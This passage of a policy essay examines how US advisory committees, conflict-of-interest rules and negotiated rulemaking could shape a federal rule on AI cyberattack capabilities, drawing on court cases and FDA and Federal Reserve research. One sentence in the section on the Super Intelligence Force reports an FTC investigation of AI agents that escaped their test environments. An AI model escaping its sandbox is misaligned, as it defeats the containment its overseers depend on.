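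Presidents have tried to limit the number of advisory committees. In 1993 President Clinton ordered agencies to abolish at least a third of those that no statute required, and by 2011 there were 41% fewer of them, according to *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, a guide by the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies how other agencies work.

The agency then writes a charter setting out the committee's mission, duties and way of operating. The new committee cannot meet until the agency has filed copies with GSA, the Library of Congress and the congressional committees that oversee it. A committee of this kind normally expires after two years unless the agency renews it.

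The charter is the official's best chance to keep the committee to questions of fact. The Act allows committees only to advise and leaves decisions to federal officials, but this offers limited protection. If the charter has members advise on when the extra duties should start, they will propose a threshold, and the agency will have to explain why if it chooses another. A better charter would limit members to factual questions, such as which tests can identify a model able to break into a defended network and how much the results vary between attempts.

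Membership must be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented and the work the committee has to do. If no statute requires the committee, the agency also gives GSA a plan for choosing members from a cross-section of people who are affected by the subject, interested in it or qualified to discuss it. For the cyberattack rule, that cross-section would include frontier developers and their critics, but also hospitals and power companies, which have to withstand the attacks, and security researchers, who may lose access to a model if its safeguards are too cautious.

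The agency announces the committee in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of official notices, at least 15 days before filing the charter. Many agencies also invite nominations there, which is an easy way to find people the developers would not have suggested.

### Running the meetings

A federal employee, called the designated federal officer, must call or approve each meeting and attend it, and may adjourn it in the public interest. The officer also approves the agenda, except on presidential committees. These powers let the officer stop a discussion of test methods from becoming a negotiation over how strict the rule should be.

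The agency normally publishes notice of each meeting at least 15 days ahead. Anyone may attend or send in a statement, and the committee keeps detailed minutes. The public can also see the papers the committee receives or writes, including drafts, apart from anything exempt under the Freedom of Information Act. In *Food Chemical News v. Department of Health and Human Services* (1992), the federal appeals court in Washington held that agencies must make these papers available without waiting for a request and, where practicable, by the day of the meeting. A company's slides on the cost of a safeguard would therefore reach its rivals and critics in time for them to object. Companies know this, and Coglianese and colleagues rated committees low at getting information out of reluctant firms.

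The agency's head can close all or part of a meeting by giving written reasons. The permitted grounds, which come from the Government in the Sunshine Act, include classified information, trade secrets, personal privacy and information whose early release would frustrate a planned agency action. An account of exactly how a model broke into a network could qualify. The agency could hear it in a short closed session, then let the public back in for the discussion of whether that network resembled a real one, most of which would not qualify. A committee that closes meetings must still publish a summary of its activities at least once a year.

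### Members who represent a company and members who do not

The Act has no conflict-of-interest rules of its own. The rules that apply to each member depend on how the agency appoints that person.

A representative speaks for an interest, such as frontier developers or hospitals, and everyone expects her to favour it. She is not a government employee. A member whom the agency appoints for her own judgement normally becomes a "special government employee", even if she is unpaid. She must disclose her finances, and federal criminal law bars her from taking part in matters that affect them. The appointing official can waive that ban if the need for her services outweighs the potential for a conflict of interest.

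Company staff usually fit better as representatives than as special government employees. Government ethics rules let special government employees on advisory committees discuss industry-wide matters that affect their outside employer, provided those matters do not affect the employer differently from the rest of its industry. But this exemption covers a member's job and not her shares, and frontier developers often pay their staff partly in shares. A rule that binds only a handful of companies may also affect each of them differently. Since 2014, even registered lobbyists have been allowed to serve as representatives, though not as special government employees.

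People who have financial ties to AI companies but don't work for them are harder to classify. A professor may consult for a developer, and a nonprofit may depend on one for money. If the agency appoints such a person to represent "academia" or "civil society", nobody checks their finances, and readers of the committee's report may take them for a neutral expert. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2004 that some agencies were appointing people as representatives when they wanted those people's own expertise. An official can avoid this by naming the company or group each representative speaks for and appointing everyone else as a special government employee.

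### Getting advice outside the Act

An agency that finds all this too slow has several lawful ways around it.

The Act covers committees that the government has "utilized", but the Supreme Court read that word narrowly in *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989). The Justice Department used to ask a committee of the American Bar Association whether possible federal judges were qualified. The Court decided that the Act did not cover this committee, because Congress could not have meant "utilized" as broadly as its everyday sense. GSA's rules now ask whether the government exercises "actual management or control" over the group. If the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, wrote a hacking test and an agency adopted it, the Act would not apply as long as the forum ran its own meetings.

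The government can also invite outsiders to a committee of officials. In 2001 President George W. Bush asked Vice President Dick Cheney to lead a group of officials in drafting an energy policy. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, and the conservative watchdog Judicial Watch alleged that energy lobbyists had taken part so fully that they were effectively members. In *In re Cheney* (2005), the Washington appeals court ordered their case dismissed. It held that an outsider is a member only if she has a vote on the committee's advice or, where the committee works by consensus, a veto. An AI executive could therefore attend every meeting, supply all the data and persuade everyone present without triggering the Act.

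In *Byrd v. EPA* (1999), the same court considered a panel that had reviewed the Environmental Protection Agency's work on benzene, a chemical that causes cancer. A contractor had chosen the panel's members and run its meeting. The court held that the Act did not apply, because the agency had neither set up nor controlled the panel. CAISI could likewise pay a consulting firm to convene a panel of developers' security staff.

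Subcommittees are exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act if they report to a parent committee rather than to an official. In President Reagan's survey of government costs, 36 task forces made up largely of businesspeople did the detailed work and passed it to an executive committee. In *National Anti-Hunger Coalition v. Executive Committee* (1983), the courts accepted that the Act covered only the executive committee. If a parent committee approves its subcommittees' drafts without much discussion, the public sees very little of the work.

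Finally, the Act applies to people who advise as a group, not to a collection of individuals who each give their own advice. The Washington appeals court explained this difference in *Association of American Physicians and Surgeons v. Clinton* (1993), a case about Hillary Clinton's health care task force. An official can put six developers in one room and ask each for its own view, as long as she does not ask them to agree.

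Some of these exemptions are sensible, since officials could not do their jobs if every conversation needed a charter. But the most influential work, such as drafting a test method, is also the easiest to move into an exempt group. An agency can still publish an exempt group's member list and papers, and Stuessy and Marchsteiner note that it may choose to apply any part of the Act to a subcommittee.

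### What a lawsuit can achieve

People who think a committee is biased or secretive can go to court, but ACUS says it is unsettled whether the Act itself gives anyone a right to sue. Most plaintiffs sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging agencies. That law does not allow suits against the President, so his own committees are harder to challenge.

Judges also disagree about whether they can rule on balance. In 1989 the consumer group Public Citizen complained that a federal committee on bacteria in food had no consumer advocates. Of the three judges who heard the case in the Washington appeals court, one thought the membership was balanced enough, another thought courts could not decide the question, and the third thought the government had broken the law, so Public Citizen lost. In 2008 the appeals court for the western states dismissed a demand for a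 public health member on trade committees because the Act gave it no standard to apply. But in 2020 the appeals court in Boston held that judges could review balance, in a case about an EPA policy that kept scientists with EPA grants off the agency's committees.

When judges do consider balance, they look at the committee's job. In *Cargill v. United States* (1999), mining companies objected to the make-up of a panel reviewing a federal study of diesel exhaust, and lost because the panel's job was technical peer review. By the same reasoning, an agency could create a committee on hacking tests without any AI developers, but it could also leave out hospitals and consumer groups.

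Lawsuits over a committee's membership can succeed in extreme cases. In 2020, Attorney General William Barr's commission on policing had only members with law enforcement backgrounds, and a judge ruled that it violated the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The judge still allowed the commission to publish its report, with a notice about the violation.

Plaintiffs who win lawsuits over advisory committees more often get the committee's papers, or a declaration that the committee was unlawful, than an order against using its advice. But in 1994 a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped the government from using a committee's report on whether the Alabama sturgeon was endangered.

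The Energy Department's Climate Working Group shows that a lawsuit can help end an advisory group but may come too late to stop the government from using its advice. In spring 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright recruited five researchers known for doubting mainstream views on how serious climate change is. They had no charter and held no public meetings. The department published their report in July, and the EPA cited it the same day when it proposed to repeal its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued in August, and Wright dissolved the group within weeks.

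The government argued that the five had only met to exchange facts or information, which GSA's rules exempt. Judge William Young rejected this argument in September, and in January 2026 he ruled that the department had violated the Act. By then the report had been public for six months. The EPA went ahead with the repeal in February, but relied mainly on its reading of the Clean Air Act, not on the report. The lawsuit may have contributed to that choice, as may a long rebuttal published by more than 85 scientists. An agency can use secret advice in a proposed rule, but it takes a risk if it relies on that advice in the final one.

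### Committees that disappeared in 2025

An agency can also end a committee or replace its members. On January 20, 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed everyone on its advisory committees. In February President Trump ordered several others closed, including those on long COVID and health equity, and told his staff to look for more to close. The Commerce Department closed committees that had advised it on economic statistics and the census.

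In June 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the committee that recommends vaccines and appointed replacements. In March 2026, a federal judge in Boston suspended most of the new appointments in a preliminary ruling, finding that the department had probably violated the Federal Advisory Committee Act.

A statute gives a committee more protection. Congress had required over half of the committees that existed in 2023, and a department cannot abolish those on its own. But it can leave them without members or meetings, so a law that creates an AI committee should also set a deadline for filling vacancies and a minimum number of meetings a year.

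### Who has advised the US government on AI

| Body | Members | What the public could see | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Advisory Committee, from 2022 | About 27 people from companies (including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic), universities, nonprofits and a union body | Open meetings and published reports | Still required by statute; prepared advice for the new administration in January 2025 |
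| Homeland Security AI Safety and Security Board, from 2024 | 22 people, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia | Names and a published framework, but no open meetings | Ended in January 2025 |
| AI Safety Institute Consortium, from 2024 | More than 200 organisations, including the main frontier developers | Names and some resulting guidance | Continued into 2025 under a revised agreement |
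| President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, appointed in March 2026 | 13 initial members, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Google co-founder Sergey Brin and Nvidia's Jensen Huang | Open meetings and papers, subject to the Act's exceptions | Appointed for the current administration |

Congress created the National AI Advisory Committee under the Advisory Committee Act but exempted it from the usual two-year expiry. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark served on it alongside academics and nonprofit leaders. But there was no binding federal AI safety rule for it to advise on, so its record is little evidence of how well such a committee would help an official write one.

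The Homeland Security board had more powerful members and fewer obligations. In his 2023 order on AI, President Biden told the department to set up the board under a law that lets the Secretary exempt committees from the Act. Its members included civil rights leaders, academics, a governor and a mayor as well as chief executives. Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas said he had deliberately left out social media companies, which excluded Meta, the most prominent American publisher of open-weight models at the time. In November 2024 the board's work led to a framework for using AI safely in critical infrastructure such as power and water. Nobody outside the board could see which suggestions had come from the companies.

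The AI Safety Institute Consortium was a research partnership whose members signed agreements with NIST to work together on testing and measurement. Because NIST ran it, the *Public Citizen* exemption for independent groups would not have helped. The better argument is that the members did joint research rather than giving collective advice. That argument weakens if the members agree on a recommended test and an agency then puts it into a rule.

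The President's science council does fall under the Act, but the Act's openness requirements do not make its membership balanced. Most of the first 13 members were technology founders, executives or investors, and none came from a consumer group or an organisation working on AI safety. One was Marc Andreessen, whose firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had lobbied against AI regulation. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a seat. The council could help decide which research to fund, but an official writing the cyberattack rule would need a different committee.

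### The committee of ten

When technology executives signed the September 2026 accord, a page of voluntary safety commitments, President Trump also suggested a committee of about ten people who would "watch over the whole enterprise", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. He was still only considering the idea and did not say who might serve, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

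On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, named after his order that agencies replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director and a former Andreessen Horowitz partner, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. Riley (2026) reported in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* that Vice President JD Vance and two cabinet secretaries will also serve. Former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and the venture capitalist David Sacks will advise from outside government. That makes nine people, and Trump's announcement did not mention a separate group of ten, so this may be the promised committee under another name.

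The task force adopted a charter in mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Any task force can have a charter, so this does not show that the Advisory Committee Act applies. The Act would not cover the task force if all its members are full-time officials, and under *In re Cheney*, Rice and Sacks do not count as members unless they have a vote or a veto.

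Clayton's own office has another way to avoid the Act. In 2010 Congress added the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to the agencies that can be exempt on national security grounds. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, so that exemption may not cover it, but Clayton's office could use the exemption for a separate panel of company experts.

Under the charter, the force must prevent "overregulation and regulatory capture that would stifle innovation and competition". This wording covers rules that shut out rivals but not rules that large developers have weakened.

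The force may also have trouble getting candid information. In October it told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But Ferguson helps lead the force, and his commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that escaped their test environments (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). A company's lawyers would hesitate to send the force a full account of such an incident, and the force has no statutory authority to demand one.

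Its report on the technology's risks and opportunities is due in early 2027. If the Act does not apply, the public will have no right under it to see the drafts or to know which companies commented on them.

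## Whether openness, balance and conflict rules change what committees advise

Lawsuits under the Advisory Committee Act settle whether an agency followed the rules, but not whether the rules lead to better advice. Most of the research on the quality of advice is about the Food and Drug Administration, whose committees of outside experts vote on questions such as whether to approve a new drug. Members declare their financial ties and the agency publishes transcripts of the votes, so researchers can check whether ties and votes are correlated. There is less research on balance and openness, and the best study of openness looked at the US central bank, not an advisory committee.

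### Financial ties and votes on drugs

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie and colleagues, 2006) covers 221 meetings that 16 FDA drug committees held from 2001 to 2004. The study came from Public Citizen, which had threatened in 2001 to sue the FDA for disclosing too little. At 73% of the meetings, at least one voting participant declared a financial conflict, most often consulting fees or investments. Only 1% of members had to stay away because of a conflict.

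In January 2002 the FDA began asking committee members to disclose the type and dollar range of each conflict, and to say whether it involved the drug's maker or a competitor. Nearly everyone complied. But the policy did not ask for the competitor's name, and the share of disclosures that included it fell from 54% to 1%. The share of members with conflicts hardly changed. People disclosed what the form asked for, so a form for an AI committee would have to ask specifically about shares, free computing power and job offers.

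The researchers had usable votes from 76 meetings and took one yes-or-no question about a specific drug from each. The proportion of members with conflicts did not predict how a committee voted. Excluding those members would have made the result less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8, but would not have reversed any outcome. Where members disagreed, those with any conflict were about 10% more likely than the others to vote for the drug.

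Most of that difference came from members with ties to a competitor of the drug's maker, who were 20% more likely to support the drug. Ties to the maker itself showed no clear effect, though only 11 meetings allowed a comparison. Lurie and colleagues suggest that the FDA may have screened out people with the closest ties to the maker, and that people who work for any drug company may tend to view the whole industry more favorably.

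*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) draws on far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. That was enough to compare members tied only to the company seeking approval with members who also had ties to its competitors. The last column below converts the results into the chance that a member votes yes, assuming a member without ties is equally likely to vote either way.

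| Member's financial ties | Odds of a yes vote, relative to a member with none | Chance of a yes vote |
|---|---|---|
| Only to the company | 1.49 | 60% |
| To the company and its competitors | 1.16, not a statistically significant difference | 54% |
| Sits on an advisory board for that company only | 4.97 | 83% |

Members who owned a stake only in the company, or were paid to speak only for it, also tended to vote more favourably, according to a summary by the Milbank Memorial Fund (2016), whose journal published the study.

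Neither study can show that money changed anyone's mind, because companies recruit advisers who already think well of their products. The cause matters less to an official choosing members than it would to a court, since the vote leans the same way regardless. But a review of 18 studies by Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, found mixed evidence that members' conflicts affect votes.

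Votes by members with conflicts of interest have occasionally decided what a committee recommended. At a 2005 meeting on COX-2 inhibitors, a class of painkillers, 93% of the votes by members who had consulted for the makers favoured the drugs, compared with 56% of the votes by members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. Pink Sheet's *Cancer Accelerated Approval On Trial* describes a later panel on cancer drugs that made six recommendations, one of which would have gone the other way without members who held conflict waivers. Officials should worry most about conflicts when they expect a close vote.

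### A stake in one developer, or in all of them

Suppose an AI committee has to judge whether tests show that a particular OpenAI model can break into a defended network. A member who owns shares in OpenAI and no other developer is in the same position as the FDA advisers with a stake only in the company seeking approval, and should not vote. An academic who consults for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google is more like the advisers with ties to several companies, who voted much as unpaid members did.

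If the question is instead whether every developer should have to run an expensive test, all three of the academic's clients would rather avoid the cost, so her ties no longer offset each other. Pham-Kanter's reassuring result about members with several ties comes from decisions about a single company's product, where a competitor may lose if the product succeeds. It does not show that such members are neutral about rules for a whole industry, and Lurie and colleagues' result for competitors gives some reason to doubt that they are.

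Federal ethics rules are more relaxed because they exempt industry-wide matters. A chemist at a large drug company that is developing an AIDS vaccine, for example, may help set standards for trials of such vaccines. The exemption makes sense if the danger is favouritism toward one firm, but capture usually involves favouritism toward the whole industry. For the cyberattack rule, the official should therefore count ties to any frontier developer as a conflict when the committee discusses requirements for all frontier developers.

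### Speakers and members who represent the public

Advisory committees also hear from the public, and companies can influence who speaks. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 cases in which the company behind the drug had paid for a public speaker's travel. HealthDay's *Most Speakers at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings Support Drug Approval* reports on 1,481 statements by public speakers between 2015 and 2023. Of these statements, 82% supported approval and 11% opposed it, and 43% of speakers disclosed a conflict. Many speakers were patients who badly wanted a treatment, so their support alone does not suggest that a company had influenced them. But the studies that Gentilini and colleagues reviewed consistently found that speakers with financial conflicts were more likely to testify in a drug's favour, with odds between 3 and 6.1 times as high. This link is stronger than any that researchers have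 found between conflicts and the votes of committee members as a whole.

Some conflicts of interest are indirect. FDA committees include a consumer representative and usually a patient representative, whom the agency appoints to speak for people other than companies. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined these representatives' paid and unpaid roles at advocacy groups and who funded those groups. At 38% of 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022, at least one representative was active in a group that took money from drug companies. At 11% of the meetings, the money came from the company whose drug was under review.

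They did not test whether these ties affected votes or discussion, and their figures are probably too low because some groups do not publish their donors. Still, the finding is relevant to the "civil society" members of an AI committee, whose nonprofits may depend on money from a developer or from a part-owner's foundation. The FDA's disclosure form gives such ties about 2% of its space, under "Other Involvements". An AI agency could ask nominees to name their organisation's largest donors and publish the answers.

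Agencies often disclose conflicts more openly than they disclose how they handle them. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) examined the 17 meetings on opioid drugs between June 2018 and May 2025. The FDA excluded members 15 times, granted one waiver for a financial conflict, and seven times authorised members to take part despite relationships that might have made them look partial. It publishes its waivers but not these authorisations, which it says ethics rules generally prevent it from disclosing. The FDA has also not finished guidance on financial conflicts that Congress required more than 13 years ago.

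### Who gets a seat

There is less research on whether a committee's balance affects its advice. In a 2001 article about the EPA's National Drinking Water Advisory Council, the political scientists Steven Balla and Jack Wright argued that Congress uses such bodies to keep an agency in touch with the interest groups that were active when the law was written. Their argument helps explain who gets a seat, but it doesn't establish whether a different council would have given different advice.

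The EPA later showed how an agency can change a committee's balance through its conflict rules. In October 2017 its administrator, Scott Pruitt, barred anyone with a current EPA research grant from the agency's advisory committees, so that members would be independent of the EPA. Until then, grant holders could serve if they kept out of matters connected with their own grants.

The rule applied to everyone, but it mainly affected university scientists, who often depend on government money. By March 2018 the number of university researchers on the EPA's Science Advisory Board had fallen from 36 to 22, according to Harvard's Environmental & Energy Law Program, while the board stayed about the same size. Harvard Law School's *Courts Strike Down EPA Advisory Committee Directive* (2020) summarises the scientists' argument in court that EPA grants are fiercely competitive and go to work on new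 problems, so the rule removed many of the people who knew most about those problems.

GAO found notable changes after January 2017 in the membership of 4 of the 18 EPA committees it reviewed. The American Institute of Physics pointed out that GAO did not examine whether the committees' advice also changed. The case is therefore good evidence that a conflict rule can substantially change a committee's membership, but the claim that the advice got worse is only plausible.

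After the Boston appeals court allowed a challenge to the policy, two other courts objected to how the EPA had adopted it. On 15 April Judge Cote (2020) struck it down in New York because the EPA had given no reason for dropping its old practice. Six days later the Washington appeals court agreed that the agency had not properly explained the change. Judge Tatel's opinion (2020) in *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler* noted that several environmental laws require the EPA to rely on scientific evidence. E&E News' *D.C. Circuit hands down ‘resounding win for science’* quotes the court's finding that the EPA had ignored "an important aspect of the problem" by not considering how the policy affected those duties.

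The EPA (2020) said in June that it would not appeal the New York decision. But the policy had been in force for two and a half years, and National Law Review's *Three Strikes and the EPA’s Scientist Advisory Committees Directive May Be Out* notes that the ruling did not make the agency reopen the membership of any committee.

If an AI agency barred everyone with a government grant from its advisory committees, it would lose university researchers but keep company engineers. Barring everyone who had ever used a developer's money or computing power might exclude many of the same researchers. The agency should work out who would be left before adopting either rule.

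### What happens behind closed doors

Karty (2002), in *Closure and Capture in Federal Advisory Committees*, looked for links between closed meetings, interest-group members and how a committee was created. Committees created jointly by Congress and an agency looked most vulnerable to improper influence, especially in the Agriculture and Commerce departments. Karty warned that these correlations might be peculiar to a six-year period in which the number of closed meetings had tripled. They also do not show that closing meetings leads to capture, since an industry that already dominates a committee may persuade it to meet in private.

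Closed meetings have since become normal. The Federation of American Scientists' *Advisory Committee Meetings Often Closed, and More from CRS* (2015) reports a congressional finding that agencies closed 71.1% of advisory committee meetings in the 2014 financial year. Many of these were meetings of panels judging grant applications, so the figure is weak evidence of how often committees that advise on rules meet in private.

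*Influence and information in U.S. bureaucracy* (Karty, 2001), an earlier study by the same researcher, used survey data on how well committees worked. It found that openness made them somewhat less effective and balanced membership made them much more effective. Karty's explanation is that officials take advice from a balanced group more seriously because they are less likely to dismiss it as self-interested. This is the most direct evidence that balance helps, though an effective committee does not necessarily give correct advice.

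Openness probably reduces effectiveness because people are more careful in public. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, could measure this at the Federal Reserve committee that sets American interest rates. The committee had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help staff write minutes, and members thought staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993 chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that transcripts had survived. The Fed soon agreed to publish past transcripts, and future ones after five years.

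Greenspan had warned Congress that members would stop airing "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions" if the public could read them. To test this, the researchers used software to count words and sort them by topic in transcripts from 1989 to 1997. Since the economy also changed in those years, they compared newer members with veterans in the same meetings. Newer members had more need to build a reputation, so publication should have affected them more. The table shows the change for a newer member relative to a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed, as a share of the average before publication.

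| | Discussion of the economy, which members prepare | Discussion of what to do, which is more spontaneous |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers mentioned | Up 48% | Up 78% |
| Statements made | No clear change | Down 34% |
| Questions asked | No clear change | Down 52% |
| Range of topics | Wider | Narrower |
| Disagreement with the chairman | Not measured | Less likely |

Hansen and colleagues call the improvement in preparation a discipline effect, because members prepare more when they expect an audience. They call the reluctance to question and disagree a conformity effect. To compare the two effects, they measured how much each member's topics reappeared in what colleagues later said. Newer members gained influence by this measure, including over Greenspan, which suggests that discipline mattered at least as much as conformity.

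That is encouraging for open meetings, but the measure does not show whether the Fed set better interest rates. The Fed's committee members also held official posts and met eight times a year. A researcher who joins an AI committee for two years may hope for a job at one of the companies it discusses, which could give her more reason than a central banker to keep quiet.

### Closed sessions on dangerous capabilities

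A committee on AI hacking will have to close some sessions, such as when members discuss exactly how a model broke into a network, or flaws in other companies' software that have not been patched. At the Fed, the discipline effect was clearest in members' prepared remarks and the conformity effect in unscripted discussion. This suggests that the agency could have each member write a signed assessment of the evidence before the meeting, publish it with the details of the attack removed, and summarise the closed discussion without attributing remarks to anyone. Members would still have to prepare carefully because their assessments would be public, but they could ask a naive question or change their minds without embarrassment. This is an inference from one study of central bankers, and the arrangement is unlikely to restore complete candour.

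Publishing transcripts after a few years would not stop committee members from conforming, because the Fed's five-year delay did not. Keeping a full record under seal for courts and auditors might be safer.

Committees should publish each member's vote by name, even if that makes some members more cautious. Lurie and colleagues could compare votes with financial ties only because the FDA's transcripts recorded both. If an AI committee published only its overall conclusion, outsiders could not check whether members with shares in a developer had voted differently from the rest.

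### When the agency overrules its committee

An agency can reject good advice from its committees. In November 2020 an FDA committee considered Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. Only one of the drug's two main trials was positive. Ten members voted that this trial could not serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, none voted that it could, and one was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, and three committee members resigned.

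The FDA approved aducanumab because it cleared plaques of a protein called amyloid from the brain, which the agency thought reasonably likely to help patients. At the November meeting, agency staff had told the committee that they were not relying on that argument, so the committee never voted on it. An AI agency could similarly ask its committee about one hacking test and then base the rule on another.

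An agency needs the freedom to disagree with its committee, partly because the committee might itself be captured, but Congress can make disagreement harder to hide. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA must explain why when it proposes certain rules that differ in an important way from its scientific committee's recommendations. A law creating an AI committee could include the same duty, and also require an explanation when the agency relies on evidence the committee never saw.

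An agency can also avoid unwelcome advice by not asking for any. The FDA held 38 advisory committee meetings in 2024 but only 11 from January to 6 November 2025, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer publication. It also went against its committees' votes more often in 2025, according to the National Center for Health Research's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*.

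### Too few independent experts

The evidence is strongest for openness and for conflict rules that cover ties to a single company. Publishing what members say changes how they speak, and members tied only to the company under review vote in its favor more often, though this seldom decides the result. Balance may plausibly improve advice, but the support is one survey and the EPA's experience. The evidence that closed meetings encourage capture is correlational.

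These findings apply only partly to AI, because drug regulators have far more people to choose from. Hospitals and universities employ many doctors who can judge a clinical trial without working for the company that ran it. Even so, an independent review commissioned by the FDA concluded that committees without conflicts would be expensive and slow to assemble, and perhaps unfeasible in some fields (The Tan Sheet, *Advisory Committees Free Of Conflicts May Be Unfeasible, FDA Review Says*). But in Lurie and colleagues' study, 7 of the 16 committees kept their conflict rates at or below 20%, and PharmaVoice reports that conflicts on the FDA's vaccine committee have since fallen from 11% to zero.

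Frontier AI is probably closer to the difficult fields, because few people outside the developers have run large tests on unreleased models. A strict ban on conflicts of interest could leave a committee with no members who have worked with a frontier model, while a lax rule could fill it with people who own shares in the developers.

One option is to let companies advise a committee without voting. Some FDA committees include an industry representative who may speak but not vote, although in April 2025 the agency said it would remove such members wherever the law allowed. An AI committee could include a developer's engineer as a nonvoting member to explain how a test works and answer questions.

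Many of the questions also don't require AI expertise. A statistician can judge whether 3 successes in 10 attempts are enough to support a conclusion, and someone who defends a hospital's network can say whether a simulated one is realistic. If the agency still needs a voting member with a stake in a developer, it should publish the size of the stake and explain why nobody else was suitable.

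## Negotiating a rule's text with the companies it will bind

An advisory committee can only make recommendations. In negotiated rulemaking, the companies a rule will bind meet with the agency, their critics and other affected groups to try to agree on the wording before the agency publishes a proposal. For the cyberattack rule, a lawyer from OpenAI could help write the sentence that defines when OpenAI's models trigger extra duties, and could refuse to agree to any version she disliked.

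Philip Harter, a lawyer, turned the idea into a workable procedure in a 1982 report for the Administrative Conference. He thought ordinary rulemaking had become slow and hostile, and that the parties would write better rules by bargaining face to face. The Federal Aviation Administration tried it first, in 1983, for a rule on flight crews' working hours. Congress endorsed the procedure in the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990, after supporters promised faster rules and fewer lawsuits.

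### From the convener to the final rule

An agency that is considering negotiation can first appoint a convener, who talks to the affected groups, works out who would need a seat and reports on whether they are likely to agree. The head of the agency then decides whether negotiating is in the public interest. The Act tells her to consider whether:

1. there is a need for the rule;
2. the rule will significantly affect only a limited number of identifiable interests;
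3. the agency can probably assemble a balanced committee whose members can represent those interests and will negotiate in good faith;
4. the committee will probably reach consensus within a fixed period;
5. negotiating will not unreasonably delay the rule;
6. the agency has enough money, staff and technical help, and will commit them;
7. the agency will base its proposal on the committee's consensus, as far as its legal duties allow.

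If the agency head decides to go ahead, the agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register listing the subject of the rule, the interests it will affect, the proposed committee members and a timetable. Anyone who expects the rule to affect them and thinks no proposed member will represent them has 30 days to apply for a seat. The committee may have up to 25 members, or more if the agency head finds that they are needed for balance. At least one member represents the agency. The public can attend meetings because the Advisory Committee Act generally applies. With the committee's approval, the agency can appoint a neutral facilitator to run the meetings.

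Consensus means that every interest represented on the committee agrees, unless the members unanimously adopt a looser definition. The agency's negotiator has the same rights as the other members, so neither the agency nor a company can be outvoted.

A committee that reaches consensus sends the agency a report with the text of a proposed rule. If it doesn't reach consensus, it can report the points it did agree on. The agency then publishes a proposal, takes comments and issues a final rule in the usual way, and courts give a negotiated rule no extra deference. The Act bars lawsuits over how an agency sets up the committee. In 2002 four nonprofits and a parent sued over a committee on the No Child Left Behind schools law. An appeals court ended the case three years later because they had no standing.

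### What the agency gives up

*USA Group Loan Services v. Riley* (1996), decided by the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, is the leading case on how far an agency can commit itself. It concerned student loan servicers, companies that keep records and collect payments for schools and lenders. Mistakes and some fraud by servicers had cost the government money, so in 1992 Congress authorised the Education Department to regulate them and required it to negotiate first.

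During the talks, an official promised the servicers that the Department would follow any consensus they reached unless it had compelling reasons not to. The servicers firmly agreed that they should not be liable for their mistakes. The Department made them liable anyway, and they sued, accusing it of negotiating in bad faith.

Judge Richard Posner wrote that the official's promise "sounds like an abdication of regulatory authority to the regulated" and held that nobody could enforce it. He reasoned that if an agency could bind itself during the negotiation, the public's later comments would be irrelevant, and he found no sign that Congress had wanted that.

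The servicers also complained that the Department had offered to cap their liability at the fees they earned, then withdrawn the offer when they held out for no liability at all. Posner saw nothing wrong with this, because nobody would dare make an offer that the other side could reject and later enforce. An official negotiating an AI rule can therefore suggest a threshold to see how developers react, and withdraw it if they reject it.

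If an agency departs from an agreement, the members will feel cheated and may not negotiate with it again. This pressure to keep to the agreement is part of why William Funk, a law professor, has criticised the procedure for decades. He argues that the procedure reduces the agency to one participant among many, and that under it "the facts don't matter as long as everyone is happy". He found that in the Environmental Protection Agency's negotiation over wood stoves, the parties used data as bargaining chips, and the agency later presented the bargain to the public as its own reasoned judgement.

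In *Reg Neg Redux* (2014), Schuck, who had proposed a form of negotiated rulemaking in 1979, and Kochevar reply that ordinary rulemaking also involves a good deal of hidden bargaining, and that commenters and judges will catch a negotiated rule that flouts the public interest. They assume that somebody outside the committee knows enough to object. People who don't make stoves can test them, but the public can't test an unreleased AI model. If an AI agency negotiated a rule, it would need to put in the docket every study the committee members relied on and the agency's own reasons for accepting the text.

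### Did negotiation save time?

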